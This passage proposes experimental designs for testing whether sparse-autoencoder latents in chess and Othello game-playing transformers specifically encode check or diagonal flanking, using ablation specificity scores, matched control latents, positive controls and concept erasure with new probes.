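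Check in chess makes a good example of how to carry the design over, because the rule has a definite consequence: the player may not make a move that leaves the king in check. A network that lost this information should give more probability to such moves. General damage to the network should also increase other illegal moves, such as a bishop moving like a rook. The two kinds of illegal move can therefore replace the concept and non-concept positions in the specificity score:

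$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{ignores check}} - \Delta_{\text{other illegal}}}{\mathrm{SE}[\Delta_{\text{ignores check}} - \Delta_{\text{other illegal}}]}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the average rise in the log-probability of that kind of move after the ablation. Log-probabilities are necessary because Karvonen's larger chess network almost always makes legal moves, which leaves accuracy near its maximum. The standard error should use one difference per game.

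The rest of the experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose a latent for check on one set of games, and use new games for the ablation.
2. Choose controls from the same autoencoder that are active at the same check positions with similar strength, but that follow other board properties best. Include latents for close correlates such as "an opposing queen stands within two squares of my king". Set a caliper for activity in advance.
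3. Remove the latent and each control separately, and compare their scores. Report the results separately for checks with and without a queen nearby. If the check latent does specific damage only when a queen is near, it may be serving the correlate.
4. Run a positive control. Erasing the checking piece from the activations with Karvonen's method should raise the probability of moves that ignore the check. If the score does not detect this, a low score for the latent means little.
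5. Activate the latent in positions without check, and do the same with its controls. Activating 30 matched latents together would show how much of the shift towards king moves that Kutasov and Steinberg produced is specific to check latents.

These steps test whether the network uses a particular latent. To test whether it depends on information about check at all, the researcher would have to erase that information from the layer and train new probes to confirm that it is gone. The matched control would erase the nearby-queen property by removing the same number of directions. Training new probes for both properties after each erasure would show how much erasing one also removed the other.

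The choice of layer matters more in a board game than in many language tasks, because the network can often recompute the rule from the pieces. If a researcher erases information about check from an early layer but leaves the pieces' positions intact, later layers may recompute it, so an erasure with no effect would be weak evidence that the network doesn't need the information. Erasing it from several consecutive layers would be a stronger test, provided that the researcher also erases the control property from the same layers.

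In Othello, the outcome can be the log-probability of a single square. For a latent that seems to detect flanking from A1 along the diagonal, the researcher would take positions where only the diagonal makes A1 legal, measure how much removing the latent lowers A1's log-probability, and subtract the average fall for the other legal moves in the same position. Suitable controls would be latents that are equally active in those positions but follow only part of the pattern, such as "B2 is yours". For a positive control, the researcher can use Nanda and colleagues' method to change the colour of the disc on B2 from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, which should make A1 illegal.
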